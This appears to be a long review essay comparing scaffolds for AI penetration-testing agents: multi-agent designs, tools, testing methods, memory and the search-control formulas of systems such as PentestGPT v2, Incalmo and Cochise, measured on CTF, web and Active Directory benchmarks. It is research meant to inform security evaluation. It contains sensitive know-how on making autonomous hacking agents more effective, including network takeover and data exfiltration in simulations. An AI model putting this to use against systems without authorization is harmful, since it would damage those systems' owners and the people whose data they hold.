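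The full team ran only on ten open-source web applications, this time with access to their source code. It found 19 vulnerabilities in six of them, 14 of high or critical severity, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. No single agent ran on the same applications, so we can't tell how many of the 19 required a team.

The token counts show that delegation sometimes shortened the coordinator's record. In one application, the sandbox agents processed about 7.3 million tokens and the coordinator about 300,000. In another, the coordinator was free to delegate but did most of the work itself, using about 4 million tokens while the sandbox agents used fewer than 600,000.

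### Five designs on the same targets

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) later ran the kind of comparison that the MAPTA study lacked. David and Gervais built 20 small services with one vulnerability each, ten of them web applications and ten compiled C programs ("binary" targets). They tested five designs with three models: GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. Each pairing of design and model tried every target once with the source code and once without it, for a total of 600 runs. The prompts and tools stayed the same throughout.

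The five designs worked as follows:

- The single agent writes a ranked list of suspected vulnerabilities and tests them in order until an attack works.
- Three independent workers each do what the single agent does. They never communicate. The software returns the best of their results, ranking attacks that worked above those that failed.
- Three voting peers each nominate one suspected vulnerability. The software tests the one with the most votes, then the runner-up if that fails.
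- A central planner writes a ranked list, but a specialist tests only the top entry. If the attack works, a validator checks it again.
- A hybrid has two branches, which test one suspected vulnerability each. A validator may recheck the better result.

A finding counted as validated if the agent named the right class of vulnerability and a test confirmed that the attack worked.

| Design | Validated, all runs | With source code | Without source code | Cost per validated finding | Median time to a validated finding |
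|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | 68.3% | 33.3% | $0.058 | 53 s |
| Three independent workers | 64.2% | 75.0% | 53.3% | $0.143 | 112 s |
| Three voting peers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 25.0% | $0.212 | 98 s |
| Central planner | 36.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | $0.115 | 111 s |
| Hybrid | 51.7% | 71.7% | 31.7% | $0.155 | 169 s |

The independent workers did best both with and without source code. They beat the single agent by 20.0 percentage points without it (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 33.3) and by 6.7 points with it (0.0 to 15.0), so the true gain with source code could be zero. David and Gervais calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 20 targets, so the intervals measure how much the results depend on which targets were in the set.

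The three workers validated 77 findings and the single agent 61. Multiplying the cost per finding by the number of findings gives a total of about $3.54 for the single agent's 120 runs and $11.01 for the three workers'. Each of the workers' 16 additional findings therefore cost about 47 cents, eight times the single agent's average cost per finding.

The winning team design is the single agent run three times, with a check on each attempt. It has no division of labor, messages between agents or supervisor, and anyone with a plain agent can do the same. Of the designs in which agents coordinated, only the hybrid did better than the single agent, by one validated finding in 120 runs.

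These results are weaker evidence about hierarchies in general, though. The central planner scored 36.7%, but the scaffold let it pursue only its first guess, so a wrong guess ended the run even when the right answer was second on the list. The validator couldn't correct the mistake because it could only recheck the vulnerability already chosen. By contrast, the supervisor in Zhu and colleagues' agent team could send in another specialist after a failure, and VulnBot's planner could rework a failed task.

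The ranking of the five designs largely follows how many guesses each could test. The central planner could test one. The voting peers and the hybrid could test two, and scored 45.8% and 51.7%. The single agent could work through its whole list of guesses, and the three workers had three lists. A central planner that could move on to its second and third guesses might have matched the single agent, so the experiment at least partly compares how long each design could keep trying.

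The choice of design affected the results more than the choice of model, partly because the three models happened to perform similarly. Averaged over the designs, Kimi K2 validated 52.0%, GPT-5.2 50.0% and Claude Opus 4 47.5%, a range of less than five points, while the designs differed by 27.5 points. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran one multi-agent system, D-CIPHER, with seven models on 50 CTF tasks. It solved 76% with Claude Sonnet 4 but only 8% with Llama 4 Maverick, so using a team of agents did not bring the weaker model up to the level of the stronger one.

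Memorized answers may inflate such scores. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested D-CIPHER and another agent on the larger collection from which Shao and colleagues drew their 50 tasks. The agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in that collection but only 6.3% of new tasks in live competitions.

### Why three attempts gain less than expected

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every target, and each attempt is independent. Three attempts would all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. David and Gervais's single agent had a success rate of almost exactly 50%, but three workers reached only 64.2%.

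The shortfall arises because the targets differ in difficulty, as with GPT-4o's ten attempts on InterCode-CTF. If an agent always solved six of 20 targets, never solved another six, and solved the other eight half the time, one attempt would solve 6 + 4 = 10 on average, or 50%. Only the eight uncertain targets benefit from repetition, so three attempts would solve 6 + 7 = 13 on average, or 65%, which is very close to the measured result.

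The real targets were similarly uneven. Each had 15 runs with source code and 15 without, covering every combination of design and model. With source code, all 15 runs succeeded on nine targets and all 15 failed on four. Results were mixed on the other seven, where another attempt could have made a difference. Without source code, all the runs succeeded on two targets and failed on seven, leaving 11 with mixed results. Having more such targets helps explain why the three workers gained more without source code. They scored 75% with source code, where no design could have scored above 80% because all the runs failed on four of the 20 targets.

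The simplest agent in the Turin experiment showed almost the same pattern, rising from 50% in single runs to 63% in three.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper, gives a more general account of this limit. It argues that once a team approaches its ceiling, adding agents helps little unless they share fewer failures or communicate better. Three copies of one model with the same prompt share many failures. Workers running different models might share fewer, but David and Gervais gave all the workers in a run the same model.

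A system that makes repeated attempts also has to decide when to give up on one and start another. On XBOW, MAPTA spent a median of 96 seconds and $0.073 on the tasks it solved, and 509 seconds and $0.357 on those it didn't. David and Gervais suggest stopping after about 40 tool calls, 300 seconds or $0.30. As they acknowledge, though, long runs may fail because the tasks are hard, in which case a fresh attempt would probably fail too. Stopping early would save money, but these figures don't show that spending it on another attempt would solve more tasks.

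### What the check contributes

Running three attempts helps only if something can recognize the successful one. If three agents each succeed half the time and the software picks one of their answers at random, the success rate is still 50%. A vote isn't necessarily better, since agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes. When David and Gervais had peer agents vote and allowed only their top two nominations to be tested, the peers did worse than the single agent.

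*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested independent agents without such a check. The software joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so errors by individual agents carried through to the final answer. The researchers estimated from the session records that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent reviewed the work. The effect on final results was far smaller. By their other measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On a web research benchmark, the independent agents scored 35% below a single agent in relative terms.

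Kim and colleagues found independent agents to be especially prone to errors, while David and Gervais found them to be the best design. Much of the disagreement is probably due to whether software can test the results. Web research questions rarely come with such a test, but in hacking, software can often run an attack and observe whether it worked, so two failed attempts do no harm as long as the third succeeds.

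The checker doesn't have to be another agent, either. David and Gervais's independent workers tested suspected vulnerabilities with fixed exploit probes, and the designs that added a validator agent scored lower, though for the reasons already given. In VulnBot, a language model judges whether each task succeeded, so it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the command. MAPTA's validation agent has the advantage of carrying out the attack, but David and Gervais didn't run MAPTA without it, so they can't say how many false alarms it prevented.

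Validating answers by running the attack can also reject correct ones. In the five-design study, 49 runs named the right class of vulnerability but couldn't confirm it. All 49 had access to the source code and came from four binary targets that no run validated. On two of those targets, one with a memory overflow and one with a flaw in which the program uses memory it has already released, every run with source code identified the problem but none produced a working demonstration. More workers or another round of review would not have helped, because the agents already had the right answer but lacked a way to prove it.

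This kind of check complements a model's reasoning, because even a model that reasons well can't find out whether an attack works on a particular machine without trying it. But a plain agent with a shell can try it too, so a separate validator helps only if the agent would otherwise skip the test or misread the result. A validator is more likely to be worth adding in a real audit, where there is no flag to confirm success and someone has to read every false alarm. Even then, flaws in business logic are hard to validate, since a successful demonstration may only show the application doing what its owners intended.

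### One agent against several at equal budgets

Teams usually use more tokens than single agents, so a team can look better just because its members did more reasoning in total. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled for this by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. Each question required several facts in succession. The teams split a question into steps, worked on its parts in parallel, took different roles, debated, or answered separately and let a judge choose.

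With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The best team, the debaters, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The team whose members answered separately rose from 33.3% at 1,000 tokens to 42.0% at 10,000, presumably because splitting the smaller budget had left each member too few tokens.

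Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's members write from that material. Because M comes from C, it can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can omit the decisive fact but can't add information that wasn't in the original, so an ideal reader of C would do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

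The argument applies less directly to hacking, because the inequality assumes that all the information is available at the start, whereas a hacking agent collects it by running commands. Two agents that try different commands can learn things that neither would have learned alone. The experiments also used only text questions, without tools. Handing work from one agent to another can still lose information, however, as VulnBot's results without the summarizer also show.

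Kim and colleagues tested agents that did use tools. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with matched limits on total work. The effect of a team ranged from an 81% relative improvement in financial analysis, where agents could research different topics in parallel, to a 70% decline in a planning game where each step depended on the one before. In general, extra agents stopped improving results once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

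The benchmark closest to hacking was Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that includes some security work. Independent agents did 2% better than a single agent there, and a centrally directed team did 19% worse. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so the 2% difference is very weak evidence that independent agents do better.

The 45% threshold is consistent with one result from the five-design study. David and Gervais's single agent validated 68% of vulnerabilities with source code and 33% without it, and the independent workers gained more without source code. But the voting peers and the central planner did worse than the single agent in both cases, so a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that coordination will help.

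Tran and Kiela did find that a team had an advantage when the model could no longer distinguish useful information from misleading information. They corrupted the model's input, for example by replacing some words with random ones. At 30% corruption the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the team that worked in steps was clearly better. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not reverse the result, so length alone was not the problem.

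The best remaining argument for dividing the work among agents is that it shields the coordinator from a very long record. A long penetration test can produce such a record, full of failed commands and abandoned theories. The five-design study couldn't show whether a team handles one better, because none of its 20 main targets had more than 44 lines of code. David and Gervais also ran a pilot on two targets with more than 10,000 lines each, but two are too few to settle the question.

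## Tools, security knowledge and prompts

Besides organizing a model's work with planners and teams of agents, a scaffold can change what the model can do at each step by giving it tools, information about security or instructions on how to test. Some of these additions complement reasoning, so better reasoning shouldn't replace them. But developers often add all three together, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped.

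### Interactive tools on InterCode-CTF

A basic loop waits for each command to finish, so a simple agent gets stuck when it starts a program that stays open for further instructions. One such program is a debugger, which lets a tester pause another program and inspect its memory. EnIGMA, a scaffold that Talor Abramovich and colleagues released in September 2024, added "interactive agent tools" for these programs. It solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks, and Turtayev and colleagues report that its developers credited this design for the result.

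That December, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research reached 95% without interactive tools. They banned text editors too, so the model had to change files with ordinary commands. Most of their improvements were mundane. They showed the model its whole session record and raised the limit on each output to 3,500 characters. They allowed more turns, because agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They also installed the programs and Python packages that the model kept trying to use, and required it to return commands in a fixed format (structured output) so that fewer were garbled.

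The researchers thought the biggest improvement came from ReAct, which has the model write a short thought before each command. Their final agent used GPT-4o for up to 30 turns per task, and o1-preview wrote one plan partway through. They then changed one feature at a time, giving every version up to five attempts at each task.

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 81 |
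| Plan from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra packages | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 |

Apart from the switch to a weaker model, removing structured output was the only change that reduced the number of solved tasks by more than four. Structured output makes it more likely that the shell receives the command the model intended, but it adds no security knowledge. The planning step added three solved tasks, but only one when GPT-4o wrote the plan, so most of the small gain may have come from using a stronger model for planning. Differences this small could also be chance, since the same agent often solved a task in one attempt and failed it in the next. Allowing five attempts also hides the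 benefit of any part that mainly makes a single attempt more reliable.

The lead over EnIGMA is smaller than it looks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks because twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two required looking at images and one had an outdated stored answer. Counting these as failures would lower their score to 81%, nine points above EnIGMA's. The extra attempts could account for those nine points. GPT-4 solved 13 more tasks in the original ten-command loop when it had ten attempts instead of one.

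The result shows that a model could solve nearly all of these school-level tasks without interactive tools, but it doesn't show that ordinary commands are better. The result might be different for harder tasks. Only one of the 85 tasks involved exploiting a flaw in a compiled program, where a debugger is especially useful.

Memorized answers may have helped too. One agent working on task 16 used a web address from task 54 and found that task's flag. A test in which an agent submitted flags without doing the tasks was inconclusive, but Turtayev and colleagues thought the training data probably included part of the benchmark.

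Other developers kept working on the environment. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) presents CTFAgent, which adds interactive command lines, specialist programs and short hints that appear when the model calls a program that models often misuse, such as a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code. The paper argues that a better environment matters at least as much as technical knowledge, because tracing a flaw through a large project is nearly impossible without proper tools for reading code. That may be true of large projects, but InterCode's tasks are too small to test it.

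### Access and instructions

A decompiler is a complementary part of a scaffold because it gives the model access to something it didn't have. A later model may not need compensating parts, such as a hint about how to use the decompiler.

The most basic kind of access is the ability to run commands. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes CTF challenges that people had failed to solve in eight hours with the leading chatbots of August 2025. Novices can now solve all of them in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code. The models have also improved since then, so the gain can't all be due to the tool loop.

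He and colleagues find four kinds of specialization in systems built for one type of target:

- Formal state encoding describes the target in a fixed notation, so that a conventional planning program can search for a route to the goal.
- Domain knowledge injection adds procedures or reference material for that type of target.
- A constrained action space limits the model to relevant commands.
- A specialized verification oracle is a test of success designed for the domain, such as a browser that shows whether an injected script really runs.

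Limiting the actions a model can take helps only if it would otherwise waste effort on the ones removed. A browser, by contrast, lets the model observe something new. GPT-5 failed all three cross-site scripting tasks in the Turin experiment, where no agent had a browser. AWE, a web-testing system that has a browser, solved 87% of XBOW's cross-site scripting tasks, according to He and colleagues. But AWE's agents also came with ready-made strategies for each type of vulnerability, so the browser may not account for the whole difference.

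He and colleagues conclude that specialization helps mainly with narrow classes of tasks. For instance, knowledge of common Linux misconfigurations may not help an agent with a new kind of misconfiguration.

### Incalmo's high-level orders

Incalmo, developed at Carnegie Mellon University with a co-author at Anthropic, replaces shell commands with a small set of orders. Before building it, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (*Incalmo*, 2025) tried existing agents on ten simulated company networks. The best was a model with a shell and a prompt written with the help of a security expert at an AI company. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the tasks it attempted were irrelevant to a successful attack, and it often got the relevant ones wrong. Its record also filled up with details, and one command alone returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

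Incalmo leaves the planning to the model and gives the execution to ordinary code:

1. The model writes a short Python function containing one or more of five orders: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, or copy data out.
2. Code turns each order into commands, drawing on a library of known exploits where it needs one.
3. A database stores what the code learns about machines, services and passwords. The model can query it, so those facts don't have to stay in the context window.
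4. A second service works out which routes through the network are open, and a third maintains control of the machines already taken.
5. The model receives the result and gives its next order.

Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. They counted a network as a success if the agent obtained a critical machine or file in any of five trials. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks, while the same model with a shell and the expert prompt succeeded on three. Incalmo collected every critical item on only nine networks. In some runs, the model stopped after obtaining one critical item, although it could have queried the route-finding service for what was left.

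The exploit library alone doesn't explain this gap. In one version, the model could choose from 19 smaller actions like those the code uses to carry out the five orders, and none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. Removing the model's access to the database and the route finder did less harm, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks. Having software perform each sequence of small steps correctly seems to have mattered most. When Singer and colleagues had agents running Sonnet 3.5 carry out all five orders instead of code, the system failed on all three networks they tried, although each agent had only ten interactions per order.

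However, Incalmo's developers also built the test networks. Anthropic acknowledges in a summary of the first results that the developers designed some of the tools with those scenarios in mind, and real networks would require new tools. The gap between 37 and three is therefore partly due to how well the tools matched the test networks.

In these tests, reasoning training didn't remove the need for Incalmo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, obtained some data from one of the ten networks with only the shell and the expert prompt. With Incalmo, every model succeeded on at least six. In a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, took all the data from the databases using Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 with a shell copied a single file.

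Newer models can do part of Incalmo's work themselves. Anthropic later ran the Equifax simulation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a shell and standard security programs. In that setup, Sonnet 3.5 had never found the target machines, although with Incalmo it took the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five trials. It identified the vulnerable software, recalled the flaw and wrote a working exploit. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Sonnet 4.5 took all the simulated personal data, but the detailed account of the run lists only "2+" database files.

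On five of the nine networks in that test, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo. Later models may need it on fewer networks. The Equifax flaw was famous and years old, so a model could have learned about it in training. Memory can't replace an exploit library for vulnerabilities made public after a model's training data ends.

### Active Directory tools and documentation

Attacking an Active Directory network requires many specialized programs, some with confusing options. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested a scaffold called Cochise on GOAD, with o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor, which writes the commands. The planner keeps a PentestGPT-style task tree and picks one task at a time. Each task goes to a new executor, which has up to ten rounds to carry it out on a Linux machine with security programs installed. The executor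 then reports to the planner, and the software discards the executor's record.

Happe and Cito decided not to add a searchable library of documentation because they found in early trials that OpenAI's models already knew about penetration testing. Instead, they put a few hints in the prompt, such as which of two similar programs was more stable and when to separate addresses with spaces rather than commas.

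The models' general knowledge didn't always extend to those details. Across six two-hour runs, 35.9% of the commands were invalid. One password-cracking program failed in 94% of its uses because the model omitted input or formatted it badly. Some of those failures came from the scaffold. The planner often left out information the executor needed, such as the password hash to crack, and each new executor had to learn the same syntax again.

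Cochise still took over an average of 1.8 accounts per run, because the models could correct many of their mistakes. For example, GPT-4o often gave a directory-search program the wrong option, but that option happened to print the help page, and the model used it to find the right command. It had more trouble with programs that reported a wrong setting as a network error.

Missing programs were less of a problem, since the executor installed them itself. When it couldn't use a program that needed a graphical display, it installed a command-line tool to read the data instead. But a Windows machine would have helped, because many Active Directory tools work best on Windows and Cochise had only Linux. Happe and Cito also suggest wrapping difficult programs in simple functions with clear error messages, much as the 2026 research version of PentestGPT does in its tool layer.

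Newer models do far better with a similar scaffold. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a version that still has a planner and short-lived executors but is only 630 lines of Python.

| Cochise on GOAD | Accounts taken per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o, 2025 | about 0.9 | $17.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | 15.8 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | 37.8 | $0.74 |

Both newer models took over all three of GOAD's domains (the groups of accounts and machines that make up the network) in three of five runs. The code also changed between the two studies, so the models may not account for all of the improvement. But both versions of the code ran standard programs from a Linux machine, so a large new set of attack tools can't explain it.

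Happe and Cito made only a rough comparison with a plain agent. In pilot runs, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent, completed the first stage of an attack on GOAD but got no further. They treat this as an observation about one agent and one model at one time, and they expect less scaffolding to be necessary as models improve.

Looking up documentation should remain useful for recent vulnerabilities, since a model can't recall those that weren't in its training data. PentestAgent, another system in He and colleagues' survey, searches online for published vulnerabilities. It succeeded on 74.2% of the tasks in its developers' own set of 67 targets but on only 21% of AutoPenBench, so the higher score is weak evidence of how much the searches help in general. A plain agent with internet access can also search, so a separate retrieval system may add little beyond that access.

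dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, reports a much larger benefit from specialization. NeuroSploit, the author's own system, has 22 Active Directory "agents", which are text documents containing instructions, and seven playbooks for longer attacks. It also has rules against dangerous actions and requires evidence for every claimed success. NeuroSploit covered 96% to 100% of the attack techniques in the test, while models working directly covered 21% to 54%. Both had the same security programs, so the difference must come from the instructions and the software that enforces them.

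However, measuring coverage favored NeuroSploit, because a system with a document for each technique is likely to try them all, while a model that has found one way to take over a domain doesn't need to look for others. With Opus 4.8, NeuroSploit took over all three domains in 134 minutes. The much smaller Cochise also took over all three in most of its runs with Opus 4.7. An attacker who needs only one route may therefore gain much less from the extra documents than the coverage figures suggest.

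### A testing method for each vulnerability

A comparison on websites separates the effects of tools and instructions more clearly. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities and tested Claude Code on them in four setups. The first had only Claude Code's normal abilities, such as running commands and sending web requests. The second added two tools, one for controlling a browser and one for intercepting and replaying web requests.

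The third setup kept those tools and added a dedicated agent for each type of vulnerability, each with a written testing method. For example, to check whether one customer can see another's data, the agent keeps two accounts logged in, requests every relevant address in the application's specification and compares the responses. The fourth setup did not include the extra tools. The model explored the site and suggested inputs, while fixed code ran the tests and determined whether an attack had worked.

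| Claude Code setup | Vulnerabilities found, out of 118 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal abilities | 17 | 14% |
| With browser and request tools | 36 | 31% |
| With the same tools and testing methods | 83 | 70% |
| With testing methods in fixed code, no extra tools | 68 | 58% |

(The paper's abstract gives 4–8% for the first setup and 10–19% for the second, which don't match these counts.)

The tools added 19 vulnerabilities, and the testing methods added another 47. The methods helped even without new tools, since the fixed-code version found four times as many vulnerabilities as Claude Code did with its normal abilities. The plain agent could therefore have found most of the vulnerabilities it missed, but it didn't test systematically enough.

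Dahiya and colleagues chose the vulnerabilities and work for SuperIntel, which developed the testing methods, so the methods probably fit the test unusually well. Running a separate agent for each type of vulnerability probably also takes more time per application, so part of the gain may come from extra effort. To rule that out, they would have had to give the plain agent the same budget and a simple list of vulnerability types to check.

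The methods also depend on a model that can keep following them. With the same agents and tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 of the 118 vulnerabilities and reported 45 false alarms. In longer runs, it lost track of the task and started testing addresses at random. Refusals can also distort comparisons like these, because a model that declines part of the work scores lower regardless of its ability or scaffold.

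NeuroSploit and SuperIntel's agents both did best on tests where the goal is to find as many weaknesses as possible, whereas a CTF task ends with the first successful attack. A company paying for a security audit usually wants the full list, so a systematic method could be worth having even with a model that can already find one way in unaided. More instructions don't always help, though, and security-specific prompts have lowered the score of OpenAI's Codex in at least one comparison.

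## Memory, difficulty estimates and search control

Tools and testing methods help an agent carry out a step it has chosen. In a long test, the agent also has to remember what it has found and decide which lead to spend its remaining time on. Deng and colleagues argue that scaffolds will stay useful for these two tasks however good models become, and in 2026 they presented PentestGPT v2, a research system based on that argument.

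They separate temporary problems from lasting ones. The weaknesses of the 2023 models, such as short context windows and poor knowledge of security tools, are temporary, because they are less severe in newer models. The lasting problems, in their view, come from penetration testing itself. An attack may take more than ten dependent steps, and the agent must retain facts it finds early until it needs them. It must also keep choosing between exploring the target and continuing an attack, without knowing how hard either will be.

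A scaffold that stores facts outside the model plausibly complements it. But judging how hard a path will be is a form of reasoning, so a better model might learn to do that itself.

### Why 200 runs failed

Deng and colleagues took 40 failed runs from each of five older frameworks, including the original PentestGPT, VulnBot and Cochise. Two researchers sorted the failures independently, then settled their disagreements. They called a failure a capability gap if the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out, for instance because it lacked a program or got a command wrong. They called it a complexity barrier if the agent used its tools successfully but lost its way among the possible steps.

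| Cause of failure | Type | Share of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | Capability gap | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% |
| Forgotten context | Complexity barrier | 18% |
| Premature commitment to one attack | Complexity barrier | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | Complexity barrier | 12% |
| Failure to connect the steps of an attack | Complexity barrier | 12% |

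Overall, 42% of the failures were capability gaps and 58% were complexity barriers. The mix depended on task length. Capability gaps made up 68% of the failures on XBOW, where most tasks are short, while complexity barriers made up 79% of those on GOAD.

To check the classification, the researchers gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. The documentation fixed only about 15% of PentestGPT's failures (11 of 73 percentage points), far fewer than the 68% the researchers attribute to capability gaps on XBOW. Some of the remaining failures may have needed new programs as well as documentation.

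According to Deng and colleagues, the complexity barriers all arise because an agent can't tell whether its current path will reach the goal in three steps or 30. It therefore stays too long on a dead end, or keeps exploring because it doesn't know when it has learned enough to attack. It also fails to notice that its context is filling up and that it is losing earlier findings. Human testers rely on experience to make these judgments.

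The 200 runs are weaker evidence about reasoning models in plain agents. None of the five frameworks was a plain agent, and some caused part of the forgetting. Cochise's planner, for example, left out details the executor needed. The researchers also don't break the failures down by model, although they ran the frameworks with models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. If newer models mostly eliminate tool errors, complexity barriers will make up a growing share of the failures even as they become less common.

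The introduction to the PentestGPT v2 paper reports that difficulty estimates cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability gaps unchanged. The paper doesn't describe the experiment behind those figures, so the case for these estimates rests mostly on how well the system performs.

### How PentestGPT v2 chooses its next step

PentestGPT v2 is a single agent, but code manages its memory and its choice of leads. A database outside the context window records hosts, services, login credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities. Each entry has a timestamp and a link to the point in the attack where the agent found it.

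Before each step, code assembles a context from the actions that led to the current point, the facts about the current target, and short summaries of other lines of attack, so the model never receives the whole history. When the context fills 40% of the model's window, the system starts summarizing the less relevant parts. Beyond 70%, it removes older steps but keeps the findings.

The 40% limit comes from a test in which the researchers placed 50 instructions after increasing amounts of realistic tool output. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which is a reasoning model. Newer models may stay accurate with a fuller window.

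The agent's leads form a tree with the target at its root. In the original PentestGPT, the model rewrote the tree as text. Here, code maintains it, so the model can't damage it by accident. One round works like this:

1. Code picks a branch of the tree and calculates how difficult it looks.
2. Depending on the result, the agent either gathers more information or attempts an attack.
3. A tool layer with fixed input and output formats for 38 security programs runs the necessary commands.
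4. Code records the result in the database and updates the branch's scores. If the agent has taken over a host, that host becomes the root of a new subtree.
5. If a branch still looks very difficult after three attempts, the system drops it. It may reopen the branch later if the agent finds a password that could help.

The difficulty score is called the Task Difficulty Index, or TDI:

TDI = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

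- H, the horizon, is the model's estimate of how many steps remain. Code rescales the estimates so that the shortest active branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
- E is the average strength of the evidence along the path. A working password counts as 1.0, a confirmed vulnerability with a known exploit as 0.8, a plausible weakness as 0.5 and a guess as 0.3.
- C is the fraction of the context window in use.
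- S is the agent's success rate on the branch so far, smoothed so that one or two attempts don't push it all the way to 0 or 1.

A higher index means a harder path. The agent gathers information when the index is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. Between those thresholds, the model receives the scores and chooses what to do.

Suppose a branch has H = 0.9, E = 0.5, C = 0.3 and S = 0.25. The usual smoothing formula, (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2), gives this value of S after two failures and no successes. Then:

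TDI = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.63

This is above 0.6, so the agent gathers more information. If the new information raised E to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the index would fall to 0.54 and the model would decide what to do. If it also showed that this branch was now the shortest, H would drop to 0 and the index to 0.27, and the agent would attack.

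The model supplies the step estimates behind H. In a pilot study on GOAD, GPT-4o's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when an attack takes five to ten steps. But it ranked the paths fairly well (the rank correlation with the true order was 0.71), which is why the index uses only relative estimates. This complicates the claim that agents can't judge difficulty, since even GPT-4o could partly do so when asked. The scaffold prompted it repeatedly and acted on the estimates. A reasoning model might learn to make such estimates and act on them unprompted.

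To choose a branch in the first place, the system uses a formula adapted from game-playing programs:

Score = P + √2 × √(ln N ÷ n) − 0.5 × TDI

P is the branch's promise, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely it is to succeed. Code raises it after successes and lowers it after failures. N is the total number of actions so far, and n is the number taken on this branch. The middle term raises the score of branches that have had few actions. After 20 actions, it adds 0.77 for a branch with ten of them and 1.73 for a branch with two. The last term lowers the score of branches that look difficult.

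As a result, PentestGPT v2 switched approaches much sooner than the original PentestGPT. On 13 practice machines, it explored 7.8 branches per machine, compared with 3.2, and followed a branch for about five steps before switching, compared with 12. On a hard machine called Falafel, the original system made 47 failed attempts to crack a password hash and never tried anything else. PentestGPT v2 gave up on cracking, looked up the unusual hash format and found a different way in. The documentation search also contributed to that success, since switching helps only if the agent can find a better approach.

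### What each part added

Deng and colleagues started with GPT-5.2 in a simple loop and added one part at a time to measure how much each contributed. They kept thinking mode on throughout.

| Version | XBOW tasks solved | Practice machines, out of 13 | GOAD hosts, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tool layer added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Tree search and difficulty index added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
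| Memory added (full system) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer made no difference on GOAD, while search and memory each added one compromised host. That fits the argument that long attacks fail for reasons other than a lack of tools. The full system compromised the same four hosts in all three trials. It found a way to compromise the fifth but ran out of tokens before carrying it out. GPT-5.2 was already using extended reasoning in these tests, so reasoning alone hadn't made search and memory redundant.

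The XBOW results fit the argument less well. If most failures on short tasks are capability gaps, tools should account for most of the improvement, but tools added 14 points while search and memory together added 17. The memory gain is especially surprising because the full system typically made only 12 model calls per XBOW task, and a session that short shouldn't usually require much memory.

One explanation is that the starting point was weak. The shell-only version used a sliding window, which drops the oldest material as new output arrives. Current coding agents summarize old material instead, so they would probably lose less. Some of the eight points may have come from fixing a defect that current plain agents don't have.

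Memory might also have contributed more or less if it had been added first. It came last, when the system already had good tools and a tree that stored some of its progress. GOAD has only five hosts, so each part's contribution there was a single host on a single network.

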